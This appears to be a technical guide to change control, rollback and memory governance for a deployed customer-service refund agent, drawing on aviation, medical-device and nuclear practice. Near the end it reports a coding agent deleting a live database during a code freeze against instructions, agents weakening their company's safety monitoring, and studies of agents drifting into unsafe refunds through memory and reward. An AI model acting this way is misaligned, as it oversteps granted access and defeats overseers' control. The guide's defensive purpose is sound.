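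In 2026 three changes by the same company, Anthropic, caused problems in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A faulty caching change followed on 26 March. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers less wordy, which reduced code quality. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

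The Decoder reports that in internal tests, the lower effort gave only slightly worse results on most tasks. Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Customers had better evidence. *Mystery solved* (2026), a news article that dates the wider controversy to early April, reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and more than 234,000 tool calls.

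The refund agent would have avoided these last faults because it uses the model through the provider's API, which Anthropic says was unaffected. A deployer that buys a ready-made agent also depends on the provider's prompt, default settings and caching, so it should list the whole product as SOUP.

The shop's 100 daily conversations would detect some faults of this kind, but not quickly. While the failure rate is 5%, an alarm set at 12 failures a day would go off by chance less than once in 200 days. If the rate rose to 8%, that alarm would have only about a 10% chance of going off each day. A weekly alarm set at 50 failures in 700 conversations works better. It would detect the same rise about 80% of the time, with a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. At about 3 cents a run, the checks cost $3 a day. They will still miss a brief fault that affects few requests, so staff should also record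 customers' complaints by date and compare them with the provider's incident reports.

### Whether to stay, follow, double up or host

Staying on a snapshot is the best default for an agent that pays out money. The shop's test results remain mostly valid, and it can choose when to move within the limits of the notice. But the snapshot keeps its known faults, so if customers discover a phrase that gets the model to approve refunds, the shop has to block the phrase in a filter or move the refund rule into code.

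With an alias, the deployer gets improvements without any work and avoids a sudden shutdown. An alias suits tasks in which a person checks every output, such as drafting replies for staff, but the provider can move it overnight, which makes it unsuitable for the refund agent. It may also point to an unfinished product. In January 2026, Google moved both of its "latest" aliases for general Gemini models to previews. In March, it shut down the preview behind gemini-pro-latest and redirected that preview's name to a newer one.

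Qualifying two models means testing the agent on both before every release. This roughly doubles the cost of running the tests, and the prompt may need two versions because models respond differently to the same wording. But the shop can then switch to the second model if its main one fails or disappears. Without a second model, staff would have to take over all 333 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 55 hours of work, or a full day for seven people.

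The second model preferably comes from another provider, so that one company's fault or policy does not affect both. It also needs regular use. AWS warns that customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement if they leave it idle for 15 days, and Barking Iguana, a developer's blog, notes that this puts an unused fallback at risk. The shop could send 5% of conversations, about 500 a month, to the second model to keep it in use and see how it handles real customers.

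The shop gets full control only by hosting an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. It can hash the weights, archive them with the serving software and rebuild an old baseline years later, which comes close to meeting aviation's rule on reproducibility. Nobody can retire the shop's copy. But the shop must run and secure the servers, and prevent or fix the kind of routing and configuration faults that Anthropic had. If one graphics processor costs $2 an hour, running it continuously costs about $1,460 a month before wages. At 3 cents a conversation, the provider's hosted model costs about $300 a month.

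For the refund agent, the sensible choice is a pinned snapshot with a second qualified model. An organisation with fifty agents has a better case for hosting its own model because it can spread the cost, and so does one with a high assurance level because it needs more control.

### Contract terms

A deployer large enough to negotiate should ask for:

- At least 90 days' notice before the provider retires a model, sent to a named person. By the shop's schedule, this allows two failed attempts with almost three weeks to spare.
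- No automatic switch to another model. Requests should fail after retirement, so that the agent's code can use the second model or hand conversations to staff.
- The identity of the model that answered, in every response.
- Advance notice of changes to routing, safety classifiers, sampling or default settings that could alter behaviour, or notice on the same day if the change is urgent.
- Access to the old and new models together for the whole notice period, even if the customer hasn't used one of them recently.
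- Prompt notice of quality faults, with their dates and the affected requests. The shop could then review the refunds the agent paid during a fault.
- An annual independent audit of how the provider controls changes. This would take the place of nuclear practice's supplier survey.

The second term matters most. If requests start to fail, the shop will know within minutes, but a replacement model may pay wrong refunds for days before anyone notices.

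A shop that spends $300 a month will have to accept standard terms, and Microsoft says it doesn't extend retirement dates for anyone. The shop can still choose where to buy a model. Anthropic's partners set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. Requests for a retired Gemini model typically fail on Google Cloud, at least under its May 2026 terms, whereas the Gemini API redirects them. Microsoft's customers can turn off automatic upgrades, and the shop should.

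Some sellers let customers pay to keep using a model for longer. OpenAI says that developers can sometimes buy dedicated capacity to use a model after its shutdown date. AWS offers a period of extended access to some older models, at a price the model's provider sets. According to Barking Iguana, Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in that period, and AWS documents no equivalent period for models launched since 7 September 2026.

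The shop probably has more influence over the company that hosts its order system and runs the look-up server. That company's standard contract may not mention tool descriptions, and a clause requiring a week's notice before changing them would be a small burden on the company.

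## Releasing a change, reversing it and recording problems

A new version of the refund agent can pass every test and still cause harm in use. Somebody may load the wrong file, or real customers may write things that the test conversations didn't include. The older industries therefore control the release as well as the testing, and keep a way to restore the previous version.

### Approval, and a check of what is running

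The person who wrote a prompt is a poor judge of it, because she reads what she meant to write. Someone else should therefore approve the change. In addition to the author's summary, the approver should see the exact differences between the versions, the test results, the conversations that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the plan for reversing the change. If a coding assistant drafted the change, the person who asked for it counts as the author.

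The approval covers one manifest, identified by its hash, and lapses if anyone edits an item in it afterwards. IEC 62304 has a similar rule. *Software medical device maintenance*, by Martina, Bianchini and colleagues, explains that each change must link to an approved request, so that a reader can trace the request, its approval and any problem report behind it.

After a version is approved, someone still has to make sure it is the one installed. In 2009 Airbus began to let mechanics load software into some A320 flight-control computers without removing them from the aircraft. The label on the computer no longer showed which software was inside, and some aircraft flew with the wrong version. Airbus' *A320 Family Aircraft configuration* reports that the initial causes varied, but that in every case somebody had skipped the step of displaying the software's part number in the cockpit and comparing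 it with the number on the disk. Some mechanics trusted the workshop that supplied the computer, and others only glanced at the label.

The shop can do the same check in a few minutes. After each release, someone who didn't make the change runs several conversations through the live agent. She compares the logged prompt hash, tool descriptions, permissions and model name with the manifest, and confirms that the refund tool rejects a refund of $200.01. The code should repeat the comparison daily, because an administrator can edit a permission after the release and some agents can alter their own settings.

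### A trial on 5% of customers

In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. CrowdStrike adopted this practice after it sent a faulty file to everyone at once. The Australian government's AI standard requires agencies to use phased roll-out (Statement 35) but only recommends a rollback strategy (Statement 36).

The shop gives the new version to 5% of its customers, who account for about 17 conversations a day. It assigns customers rather than conversations, so that someone who writes twice gets the same version both times. If the new version paid a wrong $200 refund in every conversation, the shop would lose about $3,400 a day, instead of the $67,000 it would lose if every customer had that version.

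The trial needs a stop rule that is set before it starts. A rule that rarely gives a false alarm on any one day can still be likely to give one during the whole trial. Suppose the current agent fails in 5% of conversations and staff read every conversation in the trial. If three failures in one day stop the trial, an equally good version would trigger the rule on only 5% of days, but over 12 days the rule would stop 46% of equally good versions (1 − 0.95¹²).

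A better rule is to stop as soon as the failures reach 17, at any point in the first 200 conversations. The total can only rise, so checking it after every conversation adds no false alarms. The chance of stopping an equally good version is the chance of 17 or more failures in 200:

1 − Σₖ₌₀¹⁶ C(200, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.4%.

| True failure rate of the new version | Chance that the rule stops the trial |
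|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 8% | 43% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 15% | Over 99% |

The trial would miss a rise from 5% to 8% more often than not, so it cannot replace the 980 test conversations. It is meant to catch large faults that the tests did not cover. Before the trial, the shop should check the 5% figure on real conversations with the old version, because these may be harder or easier than the test conversations.

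More serious failures need their own limits. The trial stops at the fourth wrong refund. An agent that makes wrong refunds at the permitted rate of one in 200 has a 1.9% chance of reaching that limit. With both rules, the risk of a false alarm is at most 4.3%. The trial also stops immediately if a single email exposes another customer's order.

After 200 conversations, or 12 days, the shop raises the share to 25% for two days and then to 100%. Staff should judge whether the agent acted correctly, not whether the customer was pleased, because the users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update seemed to like it.

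AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends alarms that restore the old version automatically. It advises setting thresholds to match the current baseline and tightening them as the agent's record improves. It warns that tight thresholds block legitimate changes but does not explain how to calculate how often this will happen. A deployer should work out the false-alarm rate before connecting an alarm to an automatic rollback.

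### The A320 reversal

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The Airbus A320 lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an unofficial copy of the US investigators' record.

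The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, the dive probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

Airbus traced the likely problem to the ELAC B computer running software version L104. Airbus' *ATA 27* (2025), its 28 November alert to operators, identifies this combination as vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions on the same type of computer were not vulnerable, so Airbus told operators to go back to the previous one, L103+.

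L104 was itself a safety improvement. It supported a programme whose aims include reducing loss of control in flight, according to Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements V12* (2026).

EASA made the reversal compulsory the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) barred aircraft in the listed configurations from carrying passengers after 29 November until their operators had dealt with the computers. Each aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. The FAA issued a matching order.

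The directive requires operators to "replace or modify each affected ELAC with a serviceable ELAC", although press reports described a return to old software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) found the emphasis on hardware odd and wondered whether the hardware that ran L104 was more sensitive to radiation.

The part numbers in the alert explain most of its wording. A loadable computer is part 3945129118 when it contains L104 and part 3945129117 when it contains L103+, so a mechanic who loads the older software changes one part into the other. Mechanics had to remove computers that cannot accept new software on the aircraft. Since loading L103+ into the same computer counted as a remedy, a difference in hardware cannot be the whole explanation.

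Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that the operation covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly 60% of the A320-family fleet in service. Airbus estimated three hours of work for each. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to do, and easyJet had finished. About 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware, which took longer. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December, and Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

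The cause is still uncertain. The US investigation was still open in the latest published record, which lists the software's design as a "possible contributing factor". Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, wrote in May that Airbus had released nothing further. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and that software can guard against this by keeping three copies of critical data. He suspects that L104 added a function without this protection and that the other computers did not cross-check, but he calls this a guess.

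EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes the computer's malfunction as a possible factor. It keeps the ban on L104 in the listed configurations and allows later versions that Airbus approves.

### Why the airlines could reverse it so quickly

Airbus and EASA could return to an older version without knowing the cause, because they had good reason to suspect L104 and trusted the older version more.

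They also knew where L104 was installed. The alert lists the aircraft configurations at risk, and a mechanic could confirm the version on any aircraft by reading the software's part number. The directive covered only aircraft with particular combinations of software, wingtips and load-control functions, not every aircraft that might run L104, so a list of software versions alone would not have identified them.

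L103+ was already approved and still available, with its own part number, loading procedure and spare computers. A corrected L104 would have needed design work, tests and certification before anyone could install it.

Finally, regulators had the authority to ground aircraft without the usual delay. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that American law lets an agency skip advance public comment when it finds "good cause". The FAA put the labour cost at $255 per aircraft for about 550 American aircraft.

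Even so, aircraft with L104 kept flying during the 29 days between the incident and the order. Returning to the older software also meant that operators lost the improvements in L104 and had to change pilots' documents to match. EASA's July directive gave operators seven days from its effective date to amend the flight manual.

The shop using the refund agent can meet the same conditions. The baseline number on each conversation log identifies the version that handled the conversation, the archive holds the previous baseline, and the shop can authorize any staff member on duty to restore it.

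### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an agent's old prompt does not undo what the agent did under the faulty version. Aviation has a milder form of this problem, because an aircraft with the wrong software leaves far fewer lasting effects than a faulty agent does. Flying with that software may put unplanned loads on the wings, and reloading the right version does not remove the resulting fatigue.

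**Refunds.** The shop may be unable to recover mistaken refunds from customers who did nothing wrong, and chasing small sums may cost more than it brings in. Customers whom the agent wrongly refused deserve more urgent attention, but they are harder to find because the payment system has no record of refunds that were not paid.

**Emails.** The shop can send a correction but cannot recall the original. If the agent promised something, the shop may have to honour it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed. If an email exposes another customer's order, the shop may also have to notify a data protection authority, generally within 72 hours in the EU.

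Suppose the faulty version saves the note "this customer does not need to return goods" to its memory. After the shop goes back to the old version, that version will read the note on the customer's next visit and may give a refund without a return. If it then writes a new note based on the first, a version with no fault of its own has spread the error. Restoring last week's copy of the memory would remove both notes, but also genuine information that customers have supplied since. The shop should therefore set suspect notes aside and let staff put back the correct ones.

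The shop can return to the old baseline only while the provider still serves its model. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring the model and moving to a new one takes 28 days, the shop has 32 days in which it can still go back, or 11 if the first attempt fails its tests. After that, it has to fall back on the second qualified model or its staff.

An old baseline can also be out of date. If one release contains both a new tone and the 60-day holiday returns period, reversing that release to undo the tone also brings back the 30-day rule, while the shop still promises 60 days on its website. The shop should keep unrelated changes in separate releases, so that it can reverse one without the other.

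### A rollback procedure for the refund agent

| Step | Who | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send new conversations to the previous baseline, hide notes written by the faulty one, and hand conversations in progress to staff | Anyone on duty | 5 minutes |
| 2. Compare the running version with the old manifest; run 20 fixed conversations and a test refund of $200.01 | Engineering, with a second person | 30 minutes |
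| 3. Block the faulty baseline, so that no automatic process can release it again | Engineering | 1 hour |
| 4. Preserve the logs and open a problem report | Quality | Same day |
| 5. List every refund, refusal, email and note from the faulty version, and later notes based on them | Quality | Same day |
| 6. Correct the errors, beginning with exposed details and wrongly refused customers | Customer service and finance | 3 working days |

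If the old baseline fails step 2, the shop turns off the refund tool and staff take over. Step 3 copies EASA's ban on reinstalling L104. Anyone on duty may start a rollback without permission, because an unnecessary return to a tested version usually does little harm. A new release needs the ordinary approval.

*Statement 35* suggests letting active requests finish during an update, to avoid interrupting the service. That makes sense for a planned release, but in a rollback it would let the faulty version complete refunds it had already begun.

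AWS recommends triggering a rollback deliberately, because a team that has never tried the procedure cannot know that it works. The shop could do this every quarter and time it. A drill would show whether, say, the old search index is missing or the only person with access to the payment system is on holiday.

### Problem reports

A problem report records what went wrong and stays open until somebody resolves the problem or accepts it with reasons. Clause 9 of IEC 62304 sets out the process, which the shop can apply to a refund for a kettle that the customer had admitted dropping:

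1. Record the problem and classify its type, scope and criticality.
2. Investigate the cause and the effect on safety, then request a change or write down why none is necessary.
3. Tell the people who need to know, such as finance.
4. Make any correction through change control.
5. Keep the records.
6. Look for trends across reports.
7. Verify that the problem is gone, that any adverse trend has reversed and that the correction has not caused a new problem.

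The clause also requires test records that identify the version, the tools, the date and the tester. Martina and colleagues implemented the process in Jira, a commercial tracking program. They separately record the version in which a fault appeared and the version that corrects it, and they cannot close a report until every task is complete. Their quality system passed external audits, but the paper does not measure whether the method reduced defects.

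Under DO-178C, the authority can approve software that still has open problems. The developer must list them in its final summary and assess their effects. FAA and EASA guidance distinguishes problems that could contribute to a serious failure, problems with a smaller effect on a function, and faults that concern only the process or the documents. The shop can attach a similar list to each release. An approver might accept that the agent sometimes hands over easy requests, but she should know about the problem when she approves the release.

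Nuclear plants run corrective action programmes under Appendix B. A plant must promptly identify and correct any "condition adverse to quality", which includes defects, failures and departures from procedure. If the condition is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, act to prevent it from happening again and report to management.

A deployer can rarely find out why a model made a particular mistake, and "the model made an error" is not a cause anyone can correct. The deployer can still prevent some repeats by enforcing the rule in code, as the shop did for order details. If it can neither find the cause nor enforce the rule, it should assume the failure will recur and decide whether the rate is tolerable.

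### Failures that nobody can reproduce

After the JetBlue flight, mechanics replaced one of the two computers. According to the airline's defect report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the system then passed its test with no further faults. The investigation could continue because the flight recorder had kept the data and investigators examined the removed computers at Thales, which made them. If the airline had closed the case when the test passed, it might have treated a design problem as one defective part.

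An agent's failures often disappear in the same way. A report on one should contain:

- the complete input, including retrieved passages, stored notes and tool results;
- the complete output, every tool request and what each tool actually did;
- the baseline number, sampling settings and model name in the response;
- the exact time, and the provider's identifier for the request;
- the harm, and how somebody noticed it;
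- the number of replays, and how many of them failed;
- similar reports, and any provider incident at about that time.

The shop must save most of this during the conversation, because it cannot reconstruct it later. The logs contain personal data, so they also need restricted access and a deletion date.

Suppose the shop replays the dropped-kettle conversation 100 times, at a cost of about $3, and the agent refuses the refund every time. By the rule of three, the failure rate on that input could still be as high as about 3%. If customers make 300 similar requests a month, the agent could wrongly grant up to nine refunds. The replays also run under today's conditions on the provider's servers, which may differ from those on the day of the failure. The shop can therefore close the report as "accepted, cause unknown", with an estimate of the possible harm, but not as "resolved".

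A trend review can find a pattern in such reports. Each month the quality team counts them by requirement, kind of request and baseline, and adjusts for the number of conversations. Suppose reports about gift cards average four a month and then reach ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more in 0.8% of months. If the team watches 12 categories with the same average, an alarm set at ten reports will go off falsely about once a year, which is acceptable when a false alarm leads to an hour of reading.

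A severe failure should prompt action the first time it happens, before there is a trend. Airbus and EASA acted on 6,000 aircraft after a single event, and the shop should act after one email containing another customer's order details.

### Emergency changes

In an emergency, waiting for the full process also does harm. The regulators in the A320 case postponed part of it. The FAA invited public comments after its order had taken effect. EASA consulted on a replacement directive in April 2026, and the July version clarified which computers it covered. Mechanics still had to check the part number before and after loading the software.

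American nuclear rules have a narrower exception. A plant's staff may depart from its licence conditions when they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate action that the licence allows. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour.

The safest emergency change is usually to restore an earlier version or switch something off. This does not work for a security flaw that is also in the older versions, because the repair then requires new code, which can introduce other faults if it is written in a hurry.

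Suppose customers discover a phrase that makes the refund agent pay 40 wrong refunds a day, averaging $80 each. Waiting for the 12-day trial would cost about $38,000, but the tests take only four hours, so the shop should run the tests and skip the trial. While the tests run, it can turn off the refund tool and pass conversations to staff. If a sixth of the day's conversations arrive in that time, staff will have about 55 to handle, or nine hours of work.

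An emergency change still needs a second person's approval, by telephone if necessary, and a record of which steps the shop skipped. The change should expire after seven days unless the usual approver has reviewed it and the quality team has completed the missing checks. Without an expiry date, a hastily written filter may still be blocking genuine customers a year later. The monthly trend review should also count emergency changes, because a rising number may mean that the ordinary process is too slow.

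## Changes the agent makes by itself

An agent can change while every hash in its manifest still matches. The refund agent changes this way whenever it saves a note about a customer. Nobody proposes these changes, so nobody classifies, tests or approves them.

### How an agent leaves its baseline

The refund agent changes itself mainly through its memory. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past actions and their ratings. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it followed a rule of thumb that linked refunds with high ratings.

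That was a small simulation with an older model. In a broader test, the researchers wrote 40 histories of actions and ratings and gave them to seven models. On average, the models put good ratings ahead of the interests of the customer or the business in 71.8% of cases, and never did so without the histories. Real memories would probably mislead a model less often than histories written for an experiment. The shop can still remove this risk by keeping customer ratings out of the agent's memory.

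Some agents also save procedures or write their own tools. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, warns that an agent may save a convoluted workaround for a simple request and keep using it. Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate example, a tool built to remove names and phone numbers from customer data left medical records with ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

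A tool's operator can also change the tool by editing its description. The refund agent's code guards against this by accepting only the approved copy of the description.

An agent that starts sub-agents writes their instructions while it runs, so no baseline contains those instructions. Ge and colleagues report that users of Claude Research, which works this way, complained that it missed readily available information. Until they added tracing, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor searches, poor sources or failed tools. A deployer can pin the tools sub-agents may use and log the instructions they receive.

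A change to an agent's settings or sequence of steps can look harmless and still make the agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a program revise a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its score on programming problems. The final workflow made three attempts at each task and selected one. A reviewer would probably have approved it, but the share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step could favour a more detailed answer, which was also more dangerous when the request was harmful.

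### Software that learns in use

Aviation's draft standard for machine learning avoids the problem by covering only models that do not adapt in use (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). SAE (2021), the engineering standards body writing the standard with EUROCAE, explained that developers train a model in a separate environment and turn learning off in the working system. They may collect data from the working system for retraining, but the retrained model must return to it as a new version. The developer must also preserve the trained model's behaviour when converting it to run on the aircraft, according to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

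The FDA allows more, and will consider change control plans that include automatic and even continuous updates. An update is automatic if software applies it with no human input, review or decision at any step, and manual otherwise. For local updates, which differ between hospitals or patients, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify them.

RAPS gives the example of an AI that predicts sepsis. A hospital begins to record two more blood measurements, which the maker has already shown to be valid inputs. The hospital may train its own copy on them if it follows the maker's protocol, and the maker remains responsible for the device. Some designs let a hospital restore the AI to an earlier state or the factory default.

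RAPS also separates human control of learning from human control of use. A doctor who can override a device controls its use, even if nobody checks what it learns. Similarly, the refund agent's daily cap and handovers to staff limit what it can do, but they do not control what it writes to memory. In the FDA's terms, each note is an automatic local update, and the "site" is a single customer.

These rules exist because evidence about one version does not cover the next. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) calls the necessary link "evidence continuity", which breaks when somebody reuses an evaluation after a change it did not cover. If the shop ran its 600 clean conversations for R4 (the returns policy) with an empty memory, they are weak evidence of how the agent will behave with a customer who has six notes. The shop cannot test every future note, but it can restrict what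 notes may contain and then test the agent with examples from across the permitted range.

### Four ways to handle memory

Suppose the agent writes 3,000 notes a month, and 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly conversations are with returning customers.

| Option | What it achieves | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid memory | Removes this route for drift | Returning customers may have to explain themselves again in 2,000 conversations a month |
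| Delete notes after 90 days | Limits how long one wrong note can act | The agent loses correct notes too |
| Review each note before the agent can use it | Catches errors that a reader can recognise | 50 hours a month at one minute per note; a customer who writes back the same day finds no note |
| Treat notes as data, with permitted contents and tests | Keeps refund rules and promises out of memory | Several days of programming, more tests, and no notes about unusual circumstances |

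Forbidding memory can reduce the performance of agents that learn how to do their work. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Their preferred design keeps records of earlier tasks, draws lessons from those records when a new task needs them, and discards the lessons afterwards. It succeeded 10 to 26 percentage points more often than a basic agent without such records. But saved lessons can do harm. With one model, an agent that kept its lessons completed 7.2% of the household tasks, while the basic agent completed 29.3%.

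The refund agent gets its procedures from the prompt and needs memory only for facts about customers, so the shop loses little by forbidding it to save procedures in memory.

An error can outlast the expiry date of the note it came from if the agent reads that note and writes a new one based on it, because the new note gets another 90 days. The new note should instead inherit the earliest expiry date among the notes it is based on. The shop should also keep the original conversation, because *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* warns that repeated summaries drift away from the facts.

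An easier approach is to instruct the model to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. When Shao and colleagues tried this, the share of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is useful but far too small a drop to rely on.

The shop's best choice is to treat notes as data and delete them after 90 days. Each note would fill one of a few fields, such as a contact preference, a delivery instruction or the number of an open case. No field would record what a customer is entitled to. If 5% of notes still need free text, staff can review those 150 a month in two and a half hours.

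The tests should include wrong notes as well as correct ones, and the agent should make the same refund decision with or without the notes. The shop can also run its 100 daily conversations twice, once without notes and once with a random sample of real notes, which costs another $3 a day. If only the runs with notes get worse, the cause is probably the memory and not a change by the provider.

### One wrong note

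Suppose the shop has not yet introduced those fields, and its normal limit for returns is 30 days. In March a courier loses a customer's parcel, so a member of staff allows the customer one late return. The agent saves this as a general permission.

| Date | Request | Notes in the input | Refund | New note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Lost parcel; staff allow one late return | None | Paid by staff | N1: "This customer may return goods late" |
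| 20 April | Blender, day 45 | N1 | $90 | N2: "Late return accepted as usual" |
| 11 May | Lamp, day 12 | N1, N2 | $40 | None |
| 8 June | Coffee machine, day 70 | N1, N2 | $140 | N3: "No time limit for this customer" |

Finance notices the June refund. An ordinary conversation log would contain the text of N1 and N2 but not their origin, and an investigator might reasonably conclude that the customer had an arrangement with the shop. To find the cause, the shop needs a log with links in both directions:

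- for each note, its number, text, date and expiry date, the agent's baseline, the conversation it came from, and the other notes in the input when the agent wrote it;
- for each refund, refusal or email, the numbers of the notes in the input.

The investigator can then go from the June refund to N1 and N2, and from N1 to the March conversation, where the permission covered a single order. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) recommends such links between actions and the records behind them, as well as quarantining new records until they pass a check. Of the 435 works it surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with rolling back its effects, so the shop may have to build much of this itself.

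A note may have been in the input without causing the refund. To test this, the shop can replay the June conversation with test versions of the tools, 20 times with the notes and 20 times without, for about $1.20. If the agent issues the refund in 18 of the runs with notes and in none of the others, the notes almost certainly caused it. Another 20 runs with N2 alone would show whether deleting N1 is enough to prevent the refund.

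Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a faulty rule does not correct the records of what an agent did under it, and the agent may infer the same rule again from those records. In tests reported in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing the memory worked better than repairing only the affected conversation, and repairing both almost eliminated the error.

The shop should therefore follow the links forward from N1 and check everything they reach. Some of it will need no repair. The lamp refund had N1 in its input but was within the 30 days, so it was correct anyway. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) similarly argues that whether a stored conclusion needs repair depends on whether the correction changes the right answer and on what the agent has stored.

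Wrong notes do the most damage when the agent has nothing to check them against. In *MemDoctor* (2026), distorting a stored value raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. The shop should therefore keep exceptions out of the agent's notes and in the order system, where staff enter them for a particular order.

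### A record is not a justification

The June refund is wrong even though the log fully explains it. Azarang builds his paper on this distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. Provenance is where something came from, traceability is how things relate, and justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision. Only a check for justifiability can block the decision.

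He applies this to releases of AI systems. A release is justifiable if the team deployed the same software, model, instructions, tools and settings that it tested. The evidence must come from that configuration, and someone entitled to approve the deployed configuration must have done so in the right order relative to the evidence. In the case that prompted the paper, a team's automated process approved a release although the field identifying the tested system was empty in all 14 evidence records.

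Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 software delivery and AI platforms and found none that records a hash of an agent's whole configuration by default. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 give configurations fixed version numbers by default, but 14 have no approval record. The survey covers what vendors document, not how their products behave, but a deployer should expect to keep its own approval records.

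The same test can apply to a single refund. For the coffee machine, a justification would be an exception that an authorised member of staff had entered for that order before the agent paid. The refund tool can reject any payment after the returns period that has no such exception. Late claims for other reasons, such as a fault, would go to a person. This check would have blocked the April refund, and N2 would never have existed.

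### Agents that change other systems

An agent can also write code, edit a database or change another agent's prompt. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he reported that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

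The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Removing its write access would have prevented the deletion whatever the model produced. Lemkin also seems to have believed the agent's statement that the deletion was irreversible, but The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. After an incident, staff should rely on documentation and backups rather than the agent's account of what is possible.

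The rule that nobody may approve their own change should apply to agents too. Having a second instance of the same model review the change, without seeing the first one's work, costs almost nothing and provides some of the benefit. In his survey, Azarang used Claude to grade the platforms in separate sessions, with the second pass blind to the first. On the model and agent platforms, the two passes agreed on 78 of 108 main grades, and comparing them exposed mistakes. In one pass, Claude had missed an approval record because it searched for the word "approval", which that platform does not use.

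Comparing two passes cannot expose a mistake that both make. In Cacioli's repeated runs, a small model that got a question wrong once was likely to get it wrong again. Suppose an agent's changes contain ten faults. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves two. If five of the faults come from errors that the model makes every time, a second instance of the model reviewing the changes may miss all five and catch 80% of the rest, leaving six. The second instance may also read the same misleading note or planted instruction as the first.

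A second instance is therefore a useful test but should not count as independent approval. A model from another provider probably shares fewer errors with the first, but a person still has to answer for the decision and needs enough time to review the change properly. If agents propose 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours, and one reviewer will start approving changes unread. The shop should limit proposals to the number its staff can review.

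The rule matters most for the controls on the agent itself. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI said its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

An agent should therefore have no write access to its own controls. For the refund agent, these include the prompt, permissions, refund limits, filters, memory rules, tests, alarms and logs. The code that runs the agent can add entries to the logs, but the agent's account must not be able to edit or delete them. Any sub-agent should have the same restrictions. The agent may still draft a change to its own prompt, which one person then submits as the author and another approves.

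## What these standards cannot establish about a stochastic model

American and European regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be so rare that nobody expects one during the service life of an aircraft type. Their guidance sets the rate at about one failure in a billion flight hours. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains the figure using the example of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose the aircraft. To keep the expected number of losses to about one, each of the 100 may occur only once in a billion hours.

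### Why testing cannot reach a billion hours

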